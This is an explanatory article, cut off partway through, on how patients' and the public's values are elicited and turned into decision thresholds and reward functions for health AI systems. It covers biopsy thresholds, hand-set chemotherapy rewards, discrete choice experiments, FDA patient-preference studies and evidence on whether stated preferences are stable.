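# Eliciting human values for reward models in health-related AI systems

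## Where an AI system's objective contains a value judgement

Hospitals and researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate the risk of disease from scans and blood tests, propose drug doses, rank candidates for donated organs and answer patients' questions. Much of this work ends in a recommendation, which depends on an estimate of what is likely to happen under each option and a judgement of how good or bad each outcome would be. Records of past patients can supply the estimate, but the judgement has to come from people. Eliciting human values here means finding out how patients, clinicians or members of the public weigh these outcomes, and writing the answer in a form a computer can use.

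Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, trace the problem of value judgements back to work by medical decision analysts in the 1950s, who separated the probability of an outcome from the value a person places on it. They think recent work on medical AI has focused mostly on the probabilities.

A *value* is what matters to a person in a health decision, such as longer life, independence or avoiding pain. A *preference* is a particular person's ranking of one option above another, such as having a biopsy rather than waiting. A *utility* is a number expressing how strongly a person favours an outcome. In machine learning, a *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each action or outcome, and developers train the AI system to make that number as large as possible. If they learn the rule from human judgements instead of writing it by hand,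 it is called a *reward model*. Training produces a *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. Patients encounter the policy's choices, but the value judgement is in the reward function, and its numbers are not guaranteed to match any patient's utilities.

### Prediction and objective

A man's blood test shows a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein that can point to prostate cancer, and a statistical model puts his risk of high-grade cancer at 10%. Doctors can check this prediction, because about 10 of every 100 men given this risk should turn out to have the disease. Deciding whether he should have a biopsy, which is invasive and painful and can cause sepsis, also requires a judgement about how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy, and follow-up data cannot supply that judgement.

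Once somebody has, the rest is arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of cancer, *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a missed cancer (a false negative) and *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a needless biopsy (a false positive), each measured against the right decision for the same patient. A biopsy is a mistake only if there is no cancer, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>. Waiting is a mistake only if there is cancer, so its expected cost is *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. The biopsy is the better choice when the second quantity exceeds the first, which rearranges to:

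$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability of disease above which testing or treating is worth its harms. It depends only on how bad a missed disease is relative to a false alarm. A patient who counts a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, while one who counts it as 4 times as bad has a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose these two men agree on every fact, including that each has a 10% risk of cancer. A biopsy has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for both. Waiting has an expected harm of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 for the first man, who should have the biopsy, and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for the second, who should not.

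The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer values from a rule of practice. A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) show in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that this means treating a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Some of the round numbers people use to explain medical AI look implausible when converted in this way. *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses an 80% likelihood of cancer to illustrate a built-in threshold. Taken literally, that would mean a needless follow-up is four times as bad as a missed cancer. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, thought it unlikely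 that many men would require even a 50% risk before having a prostate biopsy.

Whether a test is worth using depends on the threshold too. Decision curve analysis scores a test by its *net benefit*, which is the share of patients it correctly flags minus the share it wrongly flags multiplied by the odds at the threshold (1 to 4 for a threshold of 20%, 1 to 19 for 5%). Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg imagine a group of men of whom 10% have high-grade cancer, and a test that detects 40% of these cancers and is negative for 90% of the men without it. At a threshold of 20%, the test has a net benefit of 0.04 − 0.09/4, or about 0.018, while a biopsy for everyone scores −0.125. At a threshold of 5%, a biopsy for everyone scores higher than the test, at about 0.053 compared with 0.035.

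One reason prediction and objective can't be completely separated is that the harm from a missed diagnosis depends partly on how much treatment helps, which is a matter of fact. In another example from Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. Someone who considers the side effect as bad as a heart attack should take the drug only if his risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, his threshold would fall to 5% without any change in his values.

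Predictions also involve value judgements. Yu, Healey and colleagues use the example of the standard equation for estimating kidney function from a blood test, which doctors use to help decide who is eligible for a transplant. Its developers chose to maximise accuracy, and adjusted for race because this improved it. In 2020 major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for transplants, and a national task force later recommended a version without race. The choice to maximise accuracy was a value judgement, even though one can still assess how accurate the equation is.

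### Who sets the threshold

Many diagnostic AI systems produce a probability, and whoever writes the software must decide what the clinician sees. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) distinguish three designs. The software can apply a fixed threshold and show only the result, such as "recall recommended"; it can show the raw probability; or it can combine the probability with the patient's values to make a recommendation. Birch and colleagues reject the fixed threshold because it replaces the patient's weighing of false positives against false negatives with a programmer's.

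For breast screening, they propose a questionnaire modelled on those that financial advisers use to gauge an investor's appetite for risk. It would ask about false alarms, missed cancers, over-treatment and years of life at varying quality. One sample item asks whether the patient would rather risk surgical complications for a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one. The answers would go either to the clinician, who would weigh them alongside the AI system's probability, or into the system, which would make a tailored recommendation that the clinician could overturn. They advise against leaving the clinician out, because the patient-advocacy groups they surveyed resisted decisions without human input. In an interview with Washington University in St. Louis, Birch argued for using AI because well-designed software can adjust diagnostic criteria to one patient's values, which even a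 very skilful human reader cannot do.

The case against a single built-in threshold is strong, and it consists almost entirely of the biopsy example. The remedy is less settled. Birch and colleagues offer a design for further research and report no trial of the questionnaire. They concede that its wording could sway the answers, and that many patients have never heard of over-diagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have caused harm). Someone would also have to specify how to convert agreement with a statement about surgical complications into a ratio such as 19 to 1. For patients who have no preference or choose not to give one, Birch and colleagues want a sensible default threshold, so the developer's value judgement would still apply to those patients.

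### Rewards written by hand

Unlike a biopsy, which is a single decision, chemotherapy involves a series of decisions, and each dose changes the patient's condition before the next. Researchers often approach such problems with reinforcement learning. Someone first specifies the rewards, and the system then tries out actions, receives a reward after each, and gradually learns the policy with the highest total reward.

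Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) simulated 1,000 patients with a generic, made-up cancer over six monthly doses, and built a reward from survival, wellness and tumour size. Death scored −60 and cure +15. They justified the first number by noting that overall survival is the main outcome in most late-stage cancer trials, and described the second as a relatively high bonus. Those reasons support a large penalty and a sizeable bonus, but they don't justify the exact figures, which affect what the system chooses. If the other terms are ignored and an outcome with neither death nor cure scores zero, a system trained on these numbers will choose a gamble between cure and death over a certain outcome of zero whenever the chance of death is below 20%, because 0.2 × 60 equals 0.8 × 15. Some patients would accept that gamble and others would be appalled by it.

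Later reward functions also contain value judgements. In *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the penalty for killing a healthy cell is five times the reward for killing a cancer cell, and the penalty for each unit of dose equals the reward for killing 250 cancer cells. The researchers took this formula from an earlier team, so a weighting can remain in use after the project it was made for. The rewards in *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) include 120 for a complete response, 60 for a partial response, 30 for stable disease and −60 for progression.

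*Enhancing Personalized Bladder Cancer Treatment Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the oddest set of penalties, with −100 for death from bladder cancer, −10 for a recurrence and −5 for death from any other cause. The −5 may make sense as a measure of what bladder treatment can control, but it is bizarre as a measure of what matters to a patient. On these penalties alone, a treatment that prevented one recurrence but caused one death from another cause would raise the score by 5 points.

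In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019) call the −60 and +15 "somewhat arbitrary". They note that such weights depend on clinicians' personal experience, which varies between clinicians, and that nobody knows how changing the numbers would change the treatment. One radiotherapy project in the survey offers some evidence of the effect. Researchers could model aggressive, moderate or conservative treatment by changing the relative emphasis on destroying the tumour and sparing normal cells.

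### Rewards learned from choices

People who cannot say whether death is worth −60 or −600 can often say which of two treatments they would prefer. Yu, Liu and Nemati recommend comparisons for this reason. Getting from comparisons back to numbers takes a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the *logit choice model*. It assumes that the chance of choosing an option rises with its utility, without ever quite reaching certainty. For two options A and B with utilities *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub>:

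$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A} + e^{U_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)}}$$

If the utilities are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A raises it to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each option. The two-option version is also called the Bradley-Terry model. Given a set of recorded choices, an analyst looks for the utilities that make those choices most probable.

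Survey analysis and reward-model training both use this formula. In a discrete choice experiment, survey respondents choose repeatedly between options described by the same attributes. The analyst treats utility as a weighted sum of the attributes and estimates the weights. Developers of language models (systems such as chatbots that generate text) ask raters which of several answers is best. A neural network called the reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts this network until the gaps between scores predict the raters' choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Yu, Healey and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT, an early model of this type.

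Both uses are limited because the probabilities depend only on differences in utility, and doubling every utility has the same effect on them as people answering more consistently. A careless rater and a nearly indifferent one can therefore give the same pattern of answers. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies that used discrete choice experiments and found that logit models were common, but that researchers rarely checked whether respondents differed in consistency.

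### A language model told whose side to take

Users can also introduce values into a language model's objective by changing its instructions. Yu, Healey and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who might receive growth hormone. Treatment is uncontroversial for the first, an 8-year-old who is very short, has very little of the hormone and carries a mutation that explains why. The second is a 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height, whose hormone level counts as normal in many countries but not in the United States. His doctor might weigh two years of daily injections and rare side effects against little or no extra height. The boy might think a possible 2 cm well worth it, and the insurer might not. To show how instructions steer a model's advice toward different values, they gave the boy's case to OpenAI's GPT-4 and told it to answer as the treating physician, as the insurance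 company and as the boy's parents. They used only one case and three prompts, so the example does not measure how large or reliable the shift is.

The steering may not be visible to the person reading the advice. Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues argue this in a 2026 paper, summarised in the HealthManagement.org article *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*. They imagine a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned by an insurer suggests waiting and physical therapy. Both answers are clinically defensible, so the patient would struggle to spot the interest behind either. They propose a label for each clinical AI system that records how it resolves conflicts of this kind. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) took up the idea when no empirical data yet existed to fill in such labels.

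### Opinions about AI and aims for AI

Asking people what a medical AI system should aim for is different from asking what they think of medical AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults about their views of medical AI in June 2026 for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. It found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. That result is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system, but it doesn't help a developer choose a biopsy threshold, because a person who distrusts the software may still have firm views on missed cancers.

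More elaborate surveys can have the same gap. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, patients, clinicians and the public traded off features of AI tools, such as how well they work and how they present results. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 applications. But a respondent who wants an effective screening tool has not yet said how many needless biopsies they would accept to find one more cancer.

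## Stated preferences: what patients say when asked to choose

The most direct way to learn how many needless biopsies a man would accept to find one more cancer is to ask him. An interviewer could start at 5, move up to 10 if he accepts, and carry on until he refuses. His answers to these hypothetical questions are called *stated preferences*. Researchers can also study patients' actual choices. But in *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis*, Saadat, Bansback and colleagues (2025) note that these choices often reflect a doctor's recommendation or an insurer's restrictions, which is why most studies use hypothetical questions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave another reason in *Patient Preference Information* (2016), its guidance for makers of medical devices: patients can't yet have chosen a device still under review.

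### Searching for the point of indifference

The biopsy interview is an example of the *threshold technique*. van Til, Peay and colleagues (2026) describe its general form in *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*. A patient compares two treatments that have the same features at different levels, and the interviewer changes one feature of one treatment until the patient switches. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer would leave her present drug for one that would give her six more months of life but carries a 5% risk of severe nausea. The interviewer then raises the risk. She accepts 10% but refuses 15%, so the highest risk she will take for six more months is between 10% and 15%.

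A developer could use that answer almost unchanged as a limit on what an AI system may recommend to her. But it applies only to a gain of six months, and using it this way assumes that she would have stopped at the same percentage if the interviewer had started at 40% and worked down. *A Decision-Question Framework for Patient Preference Evidence in HTA and HEOR* (2026), a conference presentation, describes threshold techniques as underused and well suited to decisions about one specific risk. Of the 50 studies that van Til and colleagues reviewed, three used the technique, all by one team working on lung cancer.

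The *standard gamble* uses the same kind of search to produce a utility. The interviewer asks a person to compare living with a condition, say severe arthritis, for the rest of their life with a gamble that would either restore full health or kill them immediately. The interviewer varies the risk of death until the person cannot choose. Suppose this happens at 10%. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the gamble is worth:

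$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

The person finds life with arthritis exactly as good as this gamble, so arthritis also has a utility of 0.9. The calculation assumes that people weigh each outcome by its probability. If a man is so frightened of sudden death that he refuses almost any gamble, the calculation will give arthritis a utility close to 1, even if it makes him miserable.

In the *time trade-off*, which involves no gamble, the person compares 10 years with arthritis to a shorter life in full health. The interviewer adjusts the length of the shorter life until the two seem equally good. If that happens at 8 years, the utility is 8/10, or 0.8. This calculation assumes that every year counts the same. People who care less about the distant future lose little by giving up their last two years, so the method overstates how bad they find their illness. If each year matters 5% less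 than the one before, the same answer implies a utility of about 0.84.

The same person could score life with arthritis at 0.9 in a standard gamble and 0.8 in a time trade-off, and a system's advice could depend on which score it used. An operation that cures 85% of patients and kills the other 15% would have an expected utility of 0.85, so a system using the standard gamble score would advise against it, while one using the time trade-off score would recommend it.

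### Scores and rankings

Rating scales are easier on the patient, who marks how much something matters on a line from 0 to 100. To treat that number as a utility, a researcher has to assume that the step from 20 to 30 means as much as the step from 80 to 90. The bigger weakness is that a patient can rate everything as important without giving anything up. A woman who gives 95 to longer life and 90 to avoiding nausea has not said how much nausea she would accept for an extra month of life.

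*Swing weighting* deals with part of this problem by tying each score to a specific change. The patient ranks the attributes by how much a change from the worst level to the best would matter, gives the top change 100 points, and scores the others against it. If 12 more months of life gets 100 and a fall in the risk of nausea from 40% to 10% gets 60, the two weights are 62.5% and 37.5%. The *analytic hierarchy process* derives weights from comparisons of two attributes at a time.

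In *best-worst scaling*, patients pick the best and worst, or the most and least important, item from each of several short lists. In the simplest version, the lists contain items such as "living longer", "avoiding nausea" and "fewer hospital visits", and the patient picks the most and least important. An item's score is commonly the number of times it was picked as most important minus the number of times it was picked as least important, divided by the number of lists it was on. An item picked as most important on three of its four lists and least important on none scores 0.75. In other versions, the patient picks the best and worst features of a single treatment, such as "six more months" and "a 10% risk of nausea", or the best and worst of three or more whole treatments.

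All these versions assume that the patient judges every item on one underlying scale. The scores are only relative, so a trivial inconvenience will come top if every item on the list is trivial. When items are listed without details, the patient also has to rank "avoiding nausea" without knowing whether the risk is 2% or 80%.

### Discrete choice experiments

In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose between whole treatments, so they have to give up some of one thing to get more of another. In *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues (2025) describe it as the most common method of quantifying preferences in health care. They found 1,279 papers published from 2018 to 2023.

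To design a discrete choice experiment, a researcher first chooses the attributes and the levels each can take. *What attributes should be included in a discrete choice experiment* (Trapero-Bertran, Rodríguez-Martín and López-Bastida, 2019) reviewed 72 experiments on health technologies. The average experiment had 5.74 attributes with 3.26 levels each. Improvement in health was an attribute in 78% of them, side effects in 57% and cost in 53%. Only about a quarter of the research teams identified their attributes through interviews or similar work with the people they meant to survey, and 42% ran no pilot. In many of these experiments, patients could therefore state preferences only about attributes that researchers had chosen for them.

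The wording of the levels also affects how the answers can be used. Trapero-Bertran and colleagues suggest levels such as "few", "moderate" and "many" side effects. The FDA's 2016 guidance advised against describing risks only in words, because patients differ in how they interpret "low" and "high". Numbers are also useful for an AI system because no one can work out the penalty for a 12% risk from answers about "many side effects".

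Researchers then design the *choice sets*, the groups of options that respondents see. Six attributes with three levels each make 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, possible treatments and 265,356 pairs. No respondent could get through them all, so researchers usually select a small fraction. More than half the experiments that Trapero-Bertran and colleagues reviewed used orthogonal designs, in which the levels of different attributes vary independently. If every drug that prolonged life also caused more nausea, researchers couldn't tell which of the two had influenced a choice. Another 14% used D-efficient designs, which aim to make the estimates as precise as possible for a given number of questions.

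A small design limits what researchers can estimate. Of the 72 research teams, 31 estimated only main effects, so they assumed that an extra month of life is worth the same to a patient who feels well as to one who is constantly sick. Researchers also have to decide whether to let people answer "neither". If respondents must choose between two drugs, their answers show which one they prefer, but not whether they would take it.

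Once the answers are in, the researcher fits the logit choice model. Take an invented survey with two attributes, extra months of life and the risk of nausea in percentage points. The utility of a drug, compared with no treatment, is a weighted sum:

$$U = a \times \text{months} + b \times \text{nausea risk}$$

The researcher works out *a* and *b* from the choices. Suppose 52.5% of respondents prefer a drug that adds 6 months of life and 10 percentage points of nausea risk to a drug that adds neither. In the logit model, the gap in utility between two options is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, so 6*a* + 10*b* = ln(0.525/0.475) = 0.1. When the researcher doubles the added risk to 20 points, only 40.1% still prefer the drug, so 6*a* + 20*b* = ln(0.401/0.599) = −0.4. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 10*b* = −0.5, so *b* is −0.05 per percentage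 point of nausea risk and *a* is 0.10 per month of life. Real surveys have more questions than weights and the answers never fit perfectly, so a computer finds the weights that fit best.

With these weights, one extra month (0.10) offsets two points of nausea risk (2 × 0.05). For a gain of six months, the highest acceptable increase in risk is 0.60/0.05, or 12 percentage points. The drug that adds 6 months and 10 points has a utility of 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and the model gives the chance of choosing it as:

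$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.10}} \approx 0.52$$

The exchange rate of two points per month is less sensitive than the 52% to how consistently people answer. If they answered more consistently, both weights might double, to 0.20 and −0.10. A month would still offset two points, but the predicted share choosing the drug would rise to 55%. The 52% also doesn't show how preferences vary between people. Everyone may be close to indifferent, or about half may strongly want the drug while the rest would always refuse it.

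Published results often include a measure called relative importance, which compares how much utility changes between the worst and best levels of each attribute. It is easy to misread because it depends on the range of levels in the survey. If the survey offered 0 to 12 extra months of survival and nausea risks from 10% to 40%, survival changes utility by 1.2 and nausea changes it by 1.5, so nausea appears more important. If the researcher had offered up to 24 months, survival would change utility by 2.4 and appear more important, even though the weights and the patients' preferences are the same.

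### From survey weights to a reward function

The fitted formula can serve directly as a reward function, adding 0.10 for each expected month of life and subtracting 0.05 for each percentage point of nausea risk. Researchers have long compared drugs with a similar calculation. *Patient-Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, for example, compares antiepileptic drugs by identifying the important outcomes with patients and physicians, estimating patients' weights in a discrete choice experiment, and combining those weights with clinical trial data to get each drug's expected utility. An AI system would combine the weights with its own predictions for the individual patient instead.

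A system that maximises a reward based on these weights can turn a slight preference into a uniform recommendation. Suppose drug A adds 6 months and 10 points of nausea risk, for a reward of 0.10, and drug B adds 3 months and 2 points, for a reward of 0.20. The system will recommend B every time, even though the model that supplied the weights predicts that patients would choose B over A only 52% of the time.

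Converting a weight on risk into a penalty for an event also needs care. Reinforcement learning systems often train on simulated patients, each of whom either gets nausea or doesn't. A weight of −0.05 per percentage point of nausea risk then becomes −5 per case, equivalent to 50 months of life. This penalty is right on average as long as the risks stay within the range that respondents saw. But it gives a bizarre result for a patient who is certain to feel sick, because the system would give up four years of her life to spare her the nausea.

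Developers can instead use the survey to set a limit, allowing the system to recommend a drug that adds six months only if the drug adds less than 12 points of nausea risk. This rule is easier to check and to explain to a clinician. But under a limit alone, 1 point and 11 points are equally acceptable, so developers need another way to rank the drugs that pass.

In either form, an attribute left out of the survey gets a weight of zero. If nobody asked about hospital visits, the system will treat a weekly infusion and a tablet at home as equally good whenever survival and nausea match. Saadat and colleagues found such a gap when they updated guidelines for arthritis. Evidence had emerged that drugs called JAK inhibitors raise the risk of cancer and cardiovascular disease in some patients, but the team found no study that had measured how patients weigh those risks. A reward function built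 from the existing surveys would have given those risks no weight. Omitting an attribute can also distort the other weights. For instance, respondents may guess that a drug that prolongs life requires more time in hospital, and value it less for that reason.

Reusing another study's preference weights is hard because a developer needs to know exactly what respondents read, and only 10 of the 72 papers reviewed by Trapero-Bertran and colleagues gave even partial access to the questionnaire.

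### The FDA's obesity study

US regulators have already used preference weights from a survey to help decide whether to allow a device on the market. In a study published in January 2015, 540 US adults with a body mass index of at least 30, the usual cut-off for obesity, chose between weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features. The researchers used these choices to build a tool that calculates the smallest weight loss patients would accept from a device with given risks, or the highest risk of death they would accept for a given weight loss. A risk-tolerant patient would accept a device with a 0.01% risk of death if they lost about 10% of their body weight and kept it off for five years. *Patients at the center of regulatory decisions*, a 2013 conference abstract, describes the tool as a spreadsheet that works for any device that can be described by the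 features in the survey.

The FDA considered the survey results when it reviewed the Maestro Rechargeable System, a surgical implant for obesity. Drug Discovery and Development reported that the clinical trial missed its goal, which was for treated patients to lose at least 10% more excess weight than the control group. An advisory panel still found that the benefits outweighed the risks for the intended patients. The survey indicated that a group of patients would accept those risks for the expected weight loss, and the FDA approved the device.

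RTI International, whose health research unit ran the survey with the FDA, called this the first time a patient preference study had affected the approval of a new device. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the panel had reached the same conclusion. The more useful precedent may be the 2016 guidance, which allowed the agency to consider approving a device for a subgroup of patients who found its risks worth taking, even if the average patient did not.

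Uptake of patient preference information was slow at first. According to *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*, it had figured in only five completed device decisions by 2020, partly because companies were unsure how to design a suitable study. In March 2026 the FDA replaced the 2016 guidance with *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, which covers a device's whole life rather than focusing on the decision to allow it onto the market. In a recorded talk on the new version, FDA health economist David Gebben suggested, for example, that companies could use best-worst scaling before a trial to find out which endpoints matter most to patients.

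The guidance is not binding, and companies may still submit a device without a preference study. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026) that the FDA now advises companies running a study to give people a tutorial and a quiz before they fill in a survey on their own.

### Measuring preferences and helping people form them

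A patient who works through a dozen choices between drugs may end up with a clearer idea of what she wants. Clinicians use similar exercises for *values clarification*, the process of sorting out what matters to a person in a particular health decision. They want the patient to make a choice that suits her and may be pleased if the exercise changes her mind, whereas a researcher surveying preferences wants accurate weights for analysis and would rather not influence her views.

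Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 such methods in *Clarifying Values*. They compared explicit methods, in which the patient fills in a worksheet, uses a website or has a structured conversation, with decision aids that only describe the options or encourage people to think. In the 11 trials with suitable data, explicit methods reduced the share of people who made choices at odds with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). In 14 trials, they reduced decisional conflict, a measure of how uncomfortable people feel about a decision, by 0.20 standard deviations. Both effects are small, and the effect on decisional conflict varied a good deal between trials. Witteman and colleagues say that people making hypothetical decisions heavily influenced the main findings.

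Choices matched values best with methods in which a model calculates how well each option fits the patient's ratings. This result is somewhat circular. If a website tells a patient that surgery fits her values best, and the researchers then count surgery as the choice that matches her values, she counts as a success simply by following the website. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between the process and the outcome may explain part of the advantage.

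The more recent review by van Til and colleagues is less encouraging. It covers only methods that produce numerical preferences, and includes studies without a control group. At most three of the seven controlled comparisons found that these methods left patients with less decisional conflict than simpler alternatives did. Van Til and colleagues could not confirm that giving patients more personalised results brings their choices closer to their preferences, and they describe the evidence on effectiveness as "sparse and mixed". Together, the two reviews support offering patients an explicit exercise, but they don't show which one to use.

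Some of the individual trials are more worrying for developers of reward functions than the averages are. In two trials on bowel cancer screening that Witteman and colleagues included, the type of exercise influenced which feature of a test people named as most important, but had no effect on whether they intended to have a test. The people running these trials could reasonably treat the shift as a side issue, but it matters to a developer because the importance of each feature is what goes into the reward function.

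### From group averages to one patient

Most methods in this field describe groups, but a patient in a clinic needs preference weights of her own. Ozdemir, Veldwijk and colleagues (2025) discuss how to address this in *Unlocking Patient Preferences*, a commentary in *Value in Health*. They see promise in bringing choice exercises into consultations, because these require patients to make trade-offs that simple ratings let them avoid. The main obstacles they name are complexity, the burden on patients and doubts about the relevance of hypothetical scenarios.

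The average experiment that Trapero-Bertran and colleagues reviewed had 299 participants. If each answered ten questions, the researcher would have 2,990 choices in total but only ten from each patient. With six attributes at three levels each, and a separate weight for each level above the lowest, there are 12 weights to estimate for each patient. Ten choices are too few to estimate them without using other patients' answers or other kinds of question. The group average is a poor substitute for a patient's own weights. If half the patients would accept one point of nausea risk for an extra month and the other half would accept three, the average of two describes none of them.

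*Adaptive conjoint analysis* is one way to learn more from a short session. The patient first rates or ranks the attributes, and the software uses those answers to decide which choices to show next. It was the most common method in the review by van Til and colleagues, used in 16 of the 50 studies. The exercises in the review took patients from under 3 minutes to more than 30, which is longer than many appointments. Van Til and colleagues describe such tools as preference studies "with a sample size of 1", and want each patient to get enough information to judge the attributes that matter most.

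Inconsistent answers mostly shrink the estimated weights in a survey of hundreds of people, but in a consultation they can be useful. According to the plain-language summary of the commentary by Ozdemir and colleagues, they can be a sign that the patient needs more information, guidance or time, while consistent answers may mean that she is ready to decide. An AI system that received only her final weights would not have this information, and would produce a recommendation even if she had not yet made up her mind.

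## Whether people have stable preferences to report

The weights that an analyst estimates from a patient's survey answers describe her values only if:

1. she had a preference before anyone asked her;
2. her answers reveal it, however the researcher puts the question;
3. it lasts until the AI system uses it; and
4. it has the form that the model assumes, which is usually a weighted sum of attributes.

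In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticize developers of language models for putting far more effort into processing people's ratings than into checking whether the ratings are preferences at all. In health, some of the most detailed checks use a single question: which of two patients should get the only available kidney? Researchers have already used answers to questions like this to set weights for a kidney-exchange algorithm, so it matters whether people would give the same answers again.

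### Opinions formed during an interview

People will answer questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 1964 work by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave seemingly random answers when he asked them the same political question months apart. A person may also have real concerns but no settled ranking of them, and form one only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference.

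Both possibilities are hard to see in survey data, but interviews can reveal them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public, who imagined they were helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. Participants discussed which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices.

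Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a factor mattered as they explained their reasoning. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, then struggled with a comparison and began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information might change their judgements. Another participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," after choosing a patient with a dependent.

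These people came to the interviews with some principles already. Almost all brought up age without prompting, and almost all ruled out race, gender and religion. Many said that giving each feature a weight was the closest description of how they decided, but they could say only that one feature counted more than another, not by how much, and a reward function needs exact weights. Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they do show that the first premise can hold for a person's general principles and fail for the trade-offs between them.

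### Choosing one treatment and valuing the other more

Suppose a doctor is comparing two treatments for a patient. One has a 90% chance of adding 4 years of life, and the other has a 30% chance of adding 12. She chooses the first. But when a researcher asks how many certain years in full health would be as good as each treatment, she says 3 for the first and 5 for the second. This is a *preference reversal*, because she chose one treatment but put a higher value on the other.

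*Trust me; I know what I am doing* (Neumann-Böhme, Lipman and colleagues, 2021) tested for preference reversals among 248 medical and economics students making hypothetical decisions for other people. The students advised a terminally ill patient on treatments and a client on investments. Each time, they chose between a likely moderate gain and an unlikely large one, then put a value on both.

About half of the decisions were reversals, and 498 of the 505 reversals were in the same direction. Students who chose the likely gain then valued the long shot more highly 60% of the time, while those who chose the long shot reversed only 4% of the time. Random errors would not produce such a lopsided pattern. A common explanation is that people asked for a number of years focus on the years on offer and pay less attention to the odds. A system trained on the choices would therefore favour the safer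 treatment, while one trained on the valuations would often favour the long shot.

Medical training did little to prevent preference reversals. Medical students reversed their preferences in 56.6% of cases overall, and economics students in 45.1%. There was weak evidence that medical students did relatively better on health than on money (p = 0.06). But when they had to name a number of years themselves, they reversed on health decisions about as often as economics students (59.7% and 59.3%).

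The researchers also used choice lists, in which the student sees a series of guaranteed amounts, such as 1 year, 2 years and 3 years, and marks the point at which the guaranteed amount becomes better than the gamble. Choice lists cut reversals from 57.5% to 44.4% overall, but only to 55.0% for medical students deciding about health, a drop that could be due to chance. Neumann-Böhme and colleagues also caution that more consistent answers aren't necessarily closer to what people truly prefer.

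Other studies have found that people repeat simple choices more consistently than they repeat numbers. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer twice when researchers asked whether they would have a test, but only 14 of 42 named the same price both times. Nearly everyone wanted the tests, however, so the first result is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems.

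Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, gave the same survey twice, two weeks apart, to 220 Germans, most of whom had diabetes or rheumatic disease. When they chose between being dead and living in the worst state the survey could describe, 83% gave the same answer both times. Only 42% chose the same health problem as the worst of nine. Chance explains part of that difference, because random answers would match half the time with two options and one time in nine with nine. But most of the weights for individual people also agreed poorly between the two surveys, while the group averages barely changed. The survey could therefore supply a reward function for a population, but not a dependable one for a single patient.

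### The same kidney question twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge pairs of fictional kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. In the larger of their two studies, where they analysed answers from 52 people, six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats.

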